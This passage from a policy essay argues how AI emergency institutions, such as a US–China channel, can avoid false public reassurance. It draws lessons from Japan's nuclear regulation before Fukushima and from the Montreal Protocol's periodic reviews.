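Governments can influence which effect prevails by how they set up an institution. Making it less visible would prevent false reassurance among the public, but it would also prevent any awareness effect. It makes more sense to prevent the later steps described in the false reassurance argument.

**A published statement of what the body does not cover** is meant to counter the inference that someone is handling AI risk as a whole. It has to be in plain words. Japan's nuclear emergency guideline disclosed its limits by stating that people beyond 8 to 10 kilometres would not need to shelter unless the release exceeded a figure calculated from assumed fractions of iodine and noble gases. Few residents could have worked out that this meant "unless the containment fails". Local officials saw a related problem in 2007, when an association of prefectural governments asked the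 commission to change a passage that might make existing drills look like the early evacuations the IAEA recommended.

For the US–China channel, the extra sentence from the proposed hotline experiment would be enough. It should appear in the announcement itself, because journalists rarely read annexes. Naming the office that does deal with those effects would be better still. If no such office exists, writing the sentence would make that obvious. The nuclear negotiators did something similar when they excluded waste and promised a treaty on it.

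Routine work between crises is meant to keep people who feel reassured, especially officials, from making less effort. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends regular exchanges between technical experts and policymakers, and exercises to rehearse decisions. Godek and Elmgren propose that a US–China dialogue include routine information sharing and technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups, using experience from the two navies' maritime talks as a model. An official who sees new incident data every month is less likely to believe that the problem is solved.

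Routine work can also end up being done for show. NAIIC found that as Japan's nuclear drills grew in scope, they "lost substance" and served cosmetic purposes. Participants practised every year with a system for predicting the spread of radiation, then found the drills useless in the real accident. A member of the working group on the guidelines told the government committee that drills had people evacuate before any radiation was released because residents would not have accepted a scenario in which they left afterwards. AI exercises should therefore include scenarios that the institution is likely to fail. Some should include a slow harm, such as a steady rise in dependence on chatbots, and test when, if ever, participants would act.

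Periodic reviews of an institution's scope respond to the claim that slow harms lose attention. A fixed date forces officials to discuss what the institution leaves out, even in a year without a crisis, so they can't as easily treat a difficult subject as someone else's job. On 8 March 2011, three days before the Fukushima accident, NISA asked the Cabinet Office to have the national disaster council discuss a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster. NISA said the Cabinet Office refused because the subject was irrelevant to the council, while the Cabinet Office said the meeting had run out of time. The government committee could not establish which account was right.

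A review needs staff and independence as well as a date. The Nuclear Safety Commission set up a group in 2009 to re-examine the structure of its guidelines, but the group stopped after four meetings, partly because it lacked staff. Outside reviewers can also be too lenient. An international team that the IAEA sent to Japan in 2007 found NISA effectively independent of the government agency that promoted nuclear power. Five years later NAIIC called the regulators' independence "a mockery". A protected budget would help with staffing, and reviewers should have to ask people outside the institution, such as trade unions and consumer groups, which harms it has missed.

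Godek and Elmgren's findings suggest that a wider scope could make a US–China channel harder to sustain, but a review does not have to widen the scope of the body it examines. It could refer a neglected harm to another ministry or recommend a separate agreement, as the nuclear negotiators did with waste.

Such a recommendation may have to wait for political support. Chatham House gives the example of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase down a group of gases that warm the climate. American officials had a full draft ready years before governments adopted the amendment in 2016. The protocol also requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years, so they had a regular occasion to ask whether the controls covered enough. A review of an AI emergency body could likewise produce a draft law, such as one requiring companies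 to report job losses caused by AI, that a legislature could take up when it wanted to.
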